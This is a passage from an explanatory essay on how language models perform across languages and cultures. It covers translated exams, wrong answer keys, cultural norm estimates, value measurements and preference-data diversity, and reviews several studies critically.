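Mistral's English vocabulary was almost as close to the human texts as those texts were to each other, but its Chinese vocabulary was much further away. All six models had a larger gap in French and Chinese than in English.

The second measure concerns grammar. Software turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on, and labels each word's part of speech. An algorithm then counts the small pieces of tree that two sentences share. The measure compares the average similarity of sentences within each collection with the average similarity between the two collections. Every model differed clearly from human writers in all three languages, including English. The scores cannot be compared across languages because the labelling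 scheme is more detailed for some than for others. By themselves, they show that models have their own style, which is not necessarily English.

Counts of particular constructions are better evidence of an English influence. In 40,000 word sequences, a pronoun followed by a passive verb, as in "it was built", appeared 175 times in human English, 10 times in human Chinese and 56 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. Pairs of adjectives joined by "and" appeared 37, 4 and 22 times respectively. One of Llama's Chinese essays described the end of a contest with a literal equivalent of "the winner was announced", which is grammatical in Chinese but sounds stiff and formal.

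Exam scores did not predict how natural a model's writing was. Qwen2 scored 80% on CMMLU, a Chinese exam, and Llama 3.1 scored 55%, yet Llama's Chinese was closer to human Chinese on both measures. Guo and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers used more AI-written training text.

Training on preference pairs partly corrected the problem. In each pair, the preferred answer was written by a person in Chinese, and the rejected answer was the same text after a model had translated it into English and back. This training cut Llama 3.1's grammatical divergence when answering questions from 12.2 to 9.4 without lowering its exam score, but its vocabulary hardly changed.

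Guo and colleagues also tried to check their measures against human judgement, but annotators said they found it hard to judge naturalness from single answers, so the measures lack human validation. This difficulty also matters for reusing human judgements. Annotators normally compare two answers at a time, and if they cannot reliably notice unnatural phrasing in single answers, their preferences would reflect little of it. A reward model trained on those preferences would then learn little about naturalness, whether the judgements were collected in Chinese or in English.

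### Which exam questions depend on a place?

A model could write perfect Chinese but know little about China. Translated exams are a poor test of local knowledge because their questions come from English-language sources. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tests models in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya, criticises translated exams for keeping questions about American laws and customs while leaving out regional knowledge.

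Singh and colleagues measured how much of MMLU depends on a particular place or culture. They drew 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. About 200 annotators reviewed the questions in English and marked whether answering each one correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. At least three annotators reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. The researchers classified questions with any of the three labels as "culturally sensitive" and the rest as "culturally agnostic".

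By this standard, 792 questions, or 28%, were sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Every question in the subject Moral Scenarios was sensitive, because its instructions refer to moral standards in the US. Of the sensitive questions with a single regional label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those with a single cultural label, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 4% South Asian culture and 1.1% African culture. The United States accounted for 74% of the questions about Western culture that annotators tied to one country.

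A question labelled "culturally sensitive" requires knowledge of a particular place, usually the United States. Its answer can still be the same everywhere, as with a question about the US Constitution. A high score on these questions in Japanese shows that a model can read Japanese and answer questions about the United States, but it is very little evidence of how well the model answers questions about Japan.

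### Do the rankings change?

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each language, they ranked the models on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the 2,058 neutral and 792 sensitive ones. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, by a total of 3.7 places. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a total of 7.3 places. In languages with plenty of training text, the figures for sensitive questions were 6.8 models and 9.1 places. Cohere's Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise on the sensitive questions.

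They conclude that cultural sensitivity has a significant effect on rankings. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways:

- Neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them will resemble the full ranking almost by construction.
- There are fewer sensitive questions, which makes the scores noisier. For a model that gets 60% right, the margin of error is about 3.4 points with 792 questions and 2.1 points with 2,058. Models with similar scores will sometimes swap places by chance.
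- The subjects differ. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the neutral ones, while the share of science, technology and mathematics is 3% and 45%. A model that is better at history than at physics will climb on the sensitive set wherever the history comes from.

On average, the large open models got 66.8% of the sensitive questions right and 61.6% of the neutral ones, the opposite of what we would expect if cultural knowledge were their weak point. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the sensitive questions covering easier subjects. In a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind per language, models did worse on the sensitive questions. The results show that the choice of questions affects which model comes out ahead, but not that cultural knowledge is the reason.

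### When the right answer changes with the country

An accurate translation can leave a question with the wrong answer key if the question doesn't name the place it is about. Suppose an English-language exam includes the question "Which number should you dial for an ambulance?" with the options 911, 112, 119 and 000. The answer key, written for American readers, has 911. If someone translates the question accurately and keeps the key, 911 will still be marked correct for readers in countries that use a different number.

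| Reader's country | Language | Correct answer | Answer in the key | Mark for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 911 | 911 | Right |
| Mexico | Spanish | 911 | 911 | Right |
| Spain | Spanish | 112 | 911 | Wrong |
| Japan | Japanese | 119 | 911 | Wrong |

The Japanese answer key accepts an American phone number, so a model that gives the correct number for Japan loses the mark. In Spanish, whether the key is right depends on which Spanish speakers the exam is for, so no single key can be correct for all of them.

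A few such questions can reverse a ranking. For example, a Japanese exam might have 95 neutral questions and five like this one. Model L gets 90 of the neutral questions right and gives the Japanese answer to the other five. Model U gets 88 of the neutral questions right and gives the American answer to the other five. L scores 90 and U scores 93 with the English key, but L scores 95 and U scores 88 with a Japanese key. The English key therefore ranks U higher, although U is worse at both kinds of question.

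The exam's designers could add "in the United States" to the question. The answer key would then be correct everywhere, but the question would test knowledge about America. They could instead write an answer key for each country, which would test local knowledge, but people in different countries would then take slightly different exams.

Preference pairs can fail in the same way. If an English-speaking annotator preferred the answer that recommends calling 911, and a developer translates the pair into Japanese and keeps the label, a reward model trained on it will learn to favour advice that could delay an ambulance in Tokyo.

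### How common are such questions?

Han and colleagues tried to find them automatically by asking GPT-4o whether a cultural difference would definitely change each translated item's meaning or correct answer. They told it to answer "no" if unsure. GPT-4o flagged 1.1% of the 4.3 million items across all languages and tests, and 2.1% of those from MMLU. This is far below Singh and colleagues' 28%, mainly because the two groups asked different things. For example, a question about the US Constitution requires knowledge of America, but its correct answer stays the same when the question is translated.

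Human experts then checked about 30,000 items in 16 languages. The sample deliberately included items that GPT-4o had flagged, about 12,000 in all. By the published rates, experts agreed with only about 13% of these flags, but the figure varied widely by language:

| Language | Flagged items that experts also marked | Unflagged items that experts marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 1.3% | 0.6% |
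| Spanish | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Japanese | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Dutch | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Malay | 31.3% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 54.0% | 16.0% |

Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to flag anything involving religion or a region's particular customs, whether or not the answer would change. But experts in different languages probably applied different standards too, since it seems unlikely that culture alters the answer to four times as many flagged items in Chinese as in Japanese. In Dutch, experts were no more likely to mark an item that GPT-4o had flagged than one it hadn't.

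The team removed an item from all 61 languages if GPT-4o had flagged it in any one of them. They reasoned that even harmless flagged items assume a Western reader. The remaining items contain less about any particular place, so they are a cleaner test of command of a language.

In a typical language, experts marked fewer than one in ten of the flagged items and about one in fifty of the others. Questions whose answers change are therefore probably a small minority in standard exams, and the lack of questions about other places is the bigger defect. Even a small minority can matter at current scores. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of MMLU questions, that error rate is larger than Claude Fable 5.2's gap to English in every language in Anthropic's table except Yoruba.

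### Exams written locally

The alternative is to collect questions that people wrote for their own country. ArabicMMLU does this for North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. INCLUDE has about 197,000 questions in 44 languages, taken from regional academic and professional certification exams, and focuses on local culture and knowledge. The answer keys are also local because the questions come from local exams.

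INCLUDE's scores are hard to compare across languages, however, because each language has different questions. A lower score in Greek than in Korean could mean that the model is weaker on facts about Greece or that the Greek exams are harder. Models can still be ranked against each other within one language.

Leading models now do well on such exams. MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, from Hindi and Bengali to Odia. Anthropic's September 2026 results are nearly the same on MILU as on the translated exam:

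| Model | Global-MMLU, 42 languages | MILU, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0% | 89.3% |

The model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE, according to a reader's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 results in the Hacker News thread *System Card: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

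These scores make it hard to argue that the best models know only about America. But they are averages over languages, which can hide low scores in some of them, and exams test the local knowledge found in syllabuses and textbooks. They seldom cover how to behave at a wedding or whom to call when the water is cut off, though people may well ask an assistant about such things. A high score on INCLUDE is therefore better evidence that a model can help a student in Jakarta with coursework than that it can advise the student's parents on a family dispute.

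The language of the instructions can also affect the result. Han and colleagues note that models often score higher when the question is in the local language but the instructions are in English, because they follow English instructions better. Guo and colleagues found that models wrote more natural Chinese when the instructions were in Chinese, but for French the results varied by model. A developer may therefore have to choose between slightly better accuracy and slightly better prose. Neither experiment tested whether a model knows more about a place when the user asks in the local language. Testing this would require the same local question in both languages, and INCLUDE provides each question in only one.

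## How do local norms, politeness and values change what counts as a good answer?

An accurate, fluent answer can still be inappropriate for its reader. A routine work email, for example, may need different wording for different readers even when the message is the same.

### A correct email to a Japanese supervisor

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) studied English-to-Japanese translation in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*. They had American employees of a technology company write five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor: a request for more time to finish a report, a note declining an after-hours event, an objection to a timeline, an apology for sending wrong data and a thank-you for approving a proposal.

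GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, translated each email with three different prompts. The plain prompt only asked for a translation. The audience prompt said that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, natural-sounding tone. The etiquette prompt also explained how Japanese business emails usually open, close and address a superior.

With the plain prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name from the American original and attached an honorific suffix, *-san* or *-sama*. With the audience prompt it switched to the family name, and with the etiquette prompt it added the supervisor's job title. The plain translations also thanked the supervisor in advance for agreeing, an American habit that the other versions dropped.

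Fifty native Japanese speakers then read all 15 translations without seeing the English. On seven-point scales, they rated how appropriate each email's tone was for a supervisor and how willing they would be to go along with it:

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

The etiquette prompt beat the plain one on both measures by a statistically significant margin. The audience prompt did so only on appropriateness. The differences between the audience and etiquette prompts could be due to chance.

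The gains are modest. The largest, 0.31 points, is about a third of a standard deviation, and even the literal translations scored well above the middle of the scale. Readers found the literal translations somewhat less suitable, but not offensive. Still, someone checking the Japanese only for accuracy would have had no reason to mark them down.

Adapting the tone can also change the content. In the email about the late report, the sender explains that a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The etiquette version adds a Japanese phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Such self-criticism is a normal way to soften a request in Japanese, but an American sender who cannot read the translation would admit a fault without knowing it. The raters could not notice the addition because they never saw the original.

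A literal translation can mislead too. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by five and answers "It is possible" to signal doubt. An American reading those words in English would probably expect the report at five.

### Do models know how much norms differ?

GPT-4.5 evidently knew something about Japanese office manners, since naming the reader was enough to make it use family names. But Japan is an easy case, because people have written a great deal about its business etiquette. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested a much wider range of places and behaviour.

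In a survey, about 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours, such as singing, arguing or eating, with one of 10 situations, such as being on a bus. Researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

Their main measure, compression, compares how far societies differ in the model's estimates with how far they differ in the survey. For each scenario $i$, they took the standard deviation (SD) across societies of both sets of numbers, and then averaged the ratios:

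$$\text{compression} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150} \frac{\mathrm{SD}_i(\text{model estimates})}{\mathrm{SD}_i(\text{survey averages})}$$

A value of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much as the real ratings, and 0.5 means they vary half as much.

Compression says nothing about whether the model has the right societies at each end. Suppose three societies rate singing on a bus at −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has a compression of 0.4, but so does a model that estimates 0.4, 0 and −0.4, which has the order backwards. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between estimates and survey averages across societies. The last column of the table gives a different correlation, across the 150 scenarios within one society:

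| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models were good at identifying which behaviour suits which situation, but poor at identifying which societies are stricter about it. They also made societies look less than half as different as the survey did. Random error in the survey explains little of this, since after correcting for it, the differences between societies in the models' answers were still only 0.47 to 0.54 times as large as in the survey.

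Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when a behaviour may seem vulgar. If so, models may be least accurate about ordinary habits that people rarely write about.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. These default answers were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. A user who doesn't mention a country may therefore get answers that reflect a model's imperfect picture of American manners.

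The survey's samples did not represent whole countries, and about 70% of respondents were students. But averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. Newer versions have since replaced all four models.

### Does asking in the local language help?

Someone in Turkey would normally ask about Turkish manners in Turkish, so English prompts might understate what models know. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test for 16 societies, with prompts in a language used in each society's survey. Every model's estimates varied more between societies, but their correlation with the survey rose by only 0.04 to 0.12. For Claude Opus 4.6, the compression score doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.29.

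More variation in a model's answers doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows more about cultural differences. Suppose a model rates some behaviour half a point higher whenever the prompt is in Turkish, whichever country the question is about. If researchers ask about Turkey in Turkish and about Germany in German, that half-point looks like a cultural difference.

To separate the two, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, so the models also answered questions about Brazil in Chinese, for example. When the questions about all four societies are in the same language, a quirk of that language affects the answers about each society alike, so it cannot explain differences between them.

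They also calculated a slope, which measures how much of each surveyed difference showed up in the model's estimates. A slope of 1 means the model reproduces the differences in full, and 0 means its variation is unrelated to them.

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, own language | Slope, English | Slope, own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
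| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The language effect is clearest in GPT-5.4. Its compression was 0.75 when the prompts for each society were in that society's own language, but between 0.26 and 0.48 when the prompts for all four were in the same language. On average, these shared-language values were no higher than the value in English. The added variation came from switching languages between societies. Claude Opus 4.6 varied its estimates more in some shared languages, but not more accurately. With Turkish prompts for all four societies, its compression rose to 0.74 while its slope fell to 0.24.

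Eriksson and colleagues call the result mixed because the slope rose in GPT-5.4 and Gemini but not in the other two models. Both rises are only about as large as their standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so comparing the two countries was a simpler check. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries' survey answers, in English or Arabic, even though the prompts named the country.

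### Is the advice too individualist?

Advice about marriage or ageing parents matters more than advice about whether people may sing on a bus, and it depends on values as well as manners. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with versions for users in ten countries. In one, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while their parents need support at home.

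Two other language models rated each piece of advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country, calculated from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country's score. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while advice to Japanese users was 0.43 points less individualist than Japan's score.

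Ten prompts are very few, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. No people rated the advice, and the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.58. Google Translate produced the non-English prompts. The comparison with the survey has more serious problems:

- The survey questions often concern something else. For example, the study compares advice about seeing a therapist with how religious a country is, and advice about an arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce.
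- Some country scores are implausibly extreme. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on attitudes to divorce, which on the study's stated method would require every respondent to have given the most permissive answer.
- The extreme scores decide the direction of some gaps in advance. Japan's score is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so advice on those cannot come out as too individualist. Nigeria scores 1.00 or 1.09 on the same four, so almost any advice to a Nigerian user will.

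The size of the average gap and the contrast between Nigeria and Japan are therefore unreliable, but a general lean towards personal choice is more credible. One judge, DeepSeek-V3, rated how strongly the advice favoured autonomy at about 4.5 out of 5. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's training principles may contribute, but the average gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was just as large as Claude's.

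The wording of the dilemmas encourages that lean. For example, the woman in the career dilemma writes "I do not want to give up my career." A model that helps her keep it may be responding to what she said rather than imposing Western values, and we cannot tell which from the average opinion in her country.

### How far can such measurements be trusted?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, give a broader reason for caution. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation of the average opinions of the 15 countries in the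 data.

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. The model's answers produced a ranking of countries when it had to choose whose lives to favour, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available.

Models' preferences can be unstable even without questionnaires. Khan and colleagues also had models compare job applicants' cover letters written in individualist and collectivist styles, and the preferences shifted depending on whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Realistic dilemmas therefore do not guarantee that Jeripity Venkata's results are stable, and the study did not test other wordings.

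Eriksson and colleagues' findings are more robust. They asked models to predict what people in a society would say, which has a measurable right answer, unlike a question about a model's own values. They also repeated the test with a more direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100. Compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 for all four models in the original test and both variants. Before testing three of the four models, they publicly registered the prediction that compression would be below 1.

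Khan and colleagues recommend this kind of registration and do not regard cultural evaluations as fundamentally invalid. But their results mean that a claim such as "this model has American values" needs support from several formats before it can justify changing the model.

### When should an answer adapt?

Even perfect information about local norms would leave open when a model should follow them. Following them makes most sense when other people will judge the user by the result. An American writing to a Japanese supervisor, for example, probably wants to sound respectful and may not know how. Following Japanese norms helps the user do that, and if the model ignores them, the supervisor may think less of the user.

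People may disagree about their own local norms. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) presented 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States with social situations in which a personal wish conflicts with a local custom. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. They agreed least when the situation was set in their own country. Indians may disagree about a custom that outsiders consider settled, so a model that enforces "the Indian norm" could favour one side of a local disagreement.

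The alternative is to follow what the individual wants. Users know their own circumstances, and a national custom describes a group they may belong to only loosely. In one of Borah and colleagues' examples, Indian dining etiquette says to wait for the host, but a guest wants to start while the food is hot. Other wishes concern health, privacy or bodily comfort, and the case for following those is stronger.

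Six models, most of them small and open, had to choose between a local custom and a person's conflicting wish. Mistral 7B nearly always chose the custom, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini chose the wish most often. Models chose the wish more often in Western and Latin American settings than in much of Asia and the Middle East. A person in Seoul might therefore get less support than a person in Toronto for the same kind of wish, based on an assumption about how binding Korean customs are.

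Borah and colleagues measured this trade-off without arguing for either side. Their experiment was only in English and forced a choice that real advice can often avoid. For example, a good answer could tell the guest that the host will expect them to wait and suggest a polite way to ask about starting.

Local customs and preferences don't seem to be good guides to whether a government may restrict people's rights. Rights exist partly to protect people from their own governments and from majorities. If a model's answers supported rights only as strongly as local opinion did, the support would be weakest where people most needed it.

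In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models consistently support human rights principles. They wrote 144 scenarios in which an unnamed government limits a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and translated them into seven more languages. Eleven models responded to them, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement).

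Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The old GPT-3.5 differed most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Some of the difference may come from translation, since both the scenarios and the replies were machine-translated. But the difference is hard to justify, because the scenarios name no country and so contain no local circumstances to consider.

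A prompt can also weaken a model's commitment within one language. When the prompt told Gemma 3 27B to act as a staunch defender of government authority, its score rose from 2.27 to almost 5. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction.

Samway and colleagues use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their standard without arguing that it is universal. They acknowledge that cultures interpret some rights differently, and recommend testing other frameworks, such as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Rights also conflict with each other, and a limit on movement during a flood may be reasonable anywhere. Holding a commitment constant across languages means weighing the same circumstances in the same way, which can include accepting some restrictions.

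### What OpenAI allows to vary

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, separated binding rules from guidelines, which are defaults that can change with context. Localisation could override guidelines but nothing ranked above them, except to comply with the law.

OpenAI's statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets limits on how the company adapts its consumer products, such as ChatGPT, to different countries. Adaptation can change ChatGPT's wording and tone, but not which facts it gives or how it balances them. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that draws on the local curriculum.

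OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, the new version is built around five values, including honesty and human agency, and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. The announcement mentions new guidance on personalisation but does not mention localisation.

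The February rule works well for facts. The history of a war should not change with the reader's nationality, and the emergency number in Japan is 119 whichever language the user asks in. The rule is less clear for manners. Advice to refuse a second helping once before accepting is a matter of content as well as tone, yet it is right in some settings and wrong in others. The added apology in the Japanese email is even harder to judge, because it sounds polite but changes who is at fault.

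### When consistency is a virtue and when it is a fault

Many of these cases become easier if we separate the language of a conversation from the situation it is about. The substance of an answer should often change with the situation, but usually not with the language alone. The models in Eriksson and colleagues' four-country test often did the reverse, since their estimates shifted with the language and reflected less than half of the real differences between societies.

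When a user asks whether a government may close critical newspapers after a flood, the model's judgement should be the same in every language. If it calls the closure unacceptable in English and sensible in Hindi, Hindi speakers get a weaker defence of press freedom. The model can still describe what Indian or British law permits if the user names the country. Those descriptions will differ, but they should not depend on the language of the question.

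The supervisor's first name is the opposite case. "Dear John" is friendly and ordinary in an American office, but using a first name in Japanese can sound presumptuous. GPT-4.5's plain translation kept the first name, so consistent wording produced a less respectful email. The sender would want the Japanese email to be as respectful as the original, which requires different words.

A single answer often needs some advice that stays the same in every language and some that depends on the person's circumstances. In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, someone has had severe anxiety for almost a year and a doctor has recommended therapy, but the family considers therapy shameful. The advice to take the doctor's recommendation seriously should be equally firm in every language. The advice on how to raise the subject at home should depend on the family, because a suggestion that works for one household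 could start a damaging argument in another.

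## Do people in different countries prefer the same answers?

The best way to raise a sensitive subject at home may differ as much between two households on one street as between two countries. If most disagreement is within countries, collecting judgements country by country will still miss much of it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared disagreement within countries with disagreement between them. The team, mostly at Meta, showed the same answers to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

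### One prompt, four answers

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country to match the national population in age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also in race. The researchers chose 60 everyday prompts, including requests for travel tips, jokes, writing help and personal advice. Professionals translated all but a few of the prompts into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The exceptions did not transfer, such as one about how to get a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In India, half the participants read Hindi and half read English, depending on their preference.

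Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of four short answers to each. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, wrote all four. One was the model's default reply. The other three expressed different values, usually one from each end of a value scale and a balanced one in between.

For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

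- Traditional versus secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values stress reason, individual choice and openness to social change.
- Survival versus self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, equality and a say in public decisions.

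One prompt was "Help me talk to my mom." The traditional answer recommends deference, because a parent deserves "obedience and gratitude". The secular-rational answer treats the conversation as a problem to solve by gathering information and weighing solutions. The balanced answer advises being honest and respecting her perspective. The default reply suggests staying calm and asks what the issue is.

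A traditional or survival answer counts as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. A person's score on a dimension is the average of these values $c_i$ over their $n$ choices:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The main analysis leaves out every prompt where the person chose the default answer. Suppose someone sees seven prompts on the traditional scale, picks the default four times, and picks each of the other three answers once. Their score is (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5, the same as someone who always picks the balanced answer.

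### Countries looked alike, but individuals did not

In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle of both scales, but many people fell clearly on either side. The distributions looked similar across countries. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions account for large differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not do so for these prompts.

The spread of values within countries is probably smaller than it looks, because each person's score is based on so few choices that some of the variation is chance. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time, which leaves about three other choices per dimension. Even if everyone made those choices at random among the three non-default answers, 37% of people would score above 0.5 on a given dimension and another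 37% below it.

Chance has much less effect on national averages, each based on 3,000 people, so the similarity between countries is the firmer finding. But it applies to a narrow range of questions. The World Values Survey covers topics such as how important God is in people's lives and whether abortion is justifiable. One of the chatbot prompts is about whether a tired person may skip exercise, and the answer labelled traditional is to push through the fatigue. Italians and Indians could easily agree about that while disagreeing about religion. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the everyday, non-political prompts explain the similarity. However, Eriksson and colleagues found clear differences between societies in their survey of manners, which covered behaviour such as kissing and arguing.

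The appendix does contain one large difference between countries. People chose the default reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice would give 25%. With about 60,000 choices per country, these gaps are too large to be chance, but their cause is unclear. Llama's usual style may suit Americans best, or the default may be less appealing in translation, although half the Indian participants read it in English. Participants who paid less attention would also have chosen it less often.

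### What does the 41% figure measure?

The researchers also had 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it on the same two dimensions. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' scores align with only 41% of human preference scores.

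They got this figure by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. If those minimums were 0.6 and 0.7, for example, a person who scored 0.8 and 0.9 would count as matched, but a person who scored 0.5 and 0.9 would not.

When Americans could choose an ordinary model answer, they did so 61% of the time, but the analysis removed those choices before comparing people with models, so the figure does not mean that the other 59% dislike what models write. People and models were also scored differently. A model could get a 1 for an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one, whereas a person got a 1 only by choosing the answer at the far end. The finding that models lean the same way is therefore more credible than the exact percentage.

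The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Llama 3.1 8B's introduction to a paper on Wikipedia's importance focused on civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but on free access and saving time in Hindi. The Indian participants' preferences were similar to everyone else's, so the survey gives little reason for such a shift.

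### Why can't ordinary preference data reveal every taste?

If all models lean the same way, people who compare their answers have little chance to express any other preference. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but can only choose between an apple and a banana. Their choice shows which of the two they like better, but not that they wanted a mamey.

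The Bradley–Terry formula shows why more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose a reader's reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r(y) = q(y) + w\,v(y)$$

where $q$ is general quality, $v$ is 1 for a traditional answer and 0 for a secular one, and $w$ is how much the reader cares about the difference. The formula uses only the gap between two rewards. If both answers are secular, $v$ is 0 for each and the gap is $q(y_1) - q(y_2)$, so $w$ has disappeared. Every value of $w$ fits the reader's choices equally well, whether there are ten such pairs or ten million.

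Developers usually produce candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently. On average across models, 15% of sets of four such answers to the survey's prompts included at least one answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included at least one expressing survival values. Sampling with more randomness did not reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values expressed.

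The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The researchers did this with a short instruction, asking the model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" instead of sampling it four times. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither.

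They then tested whether training could pick up a preference from such sets. They used prompts that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had collected, with candidate answers from three sources. GPT-4o stood in for a person with a fixed taste and always picked the answer closest to one value. The table shows how often the same judge preferred Llama 3.3 70B after direct preference optimisation to the original model, so 50% means that it learned nothing:

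| Value to learn | Four samples from one model | PRISM's own answers, from 21 models | Answers written to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

One model told to vary its answers was far more useful than 21 models sampled independently. The middle column shows that standard methods can learn a little about these preferences from ordinary data, although Zhang and colleagues say they cannot. Varied answers did not always help. With only ten examples in its prompt to learn from, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse on survival values with varied answers (42.8%) than with PRISM's (49.4%).

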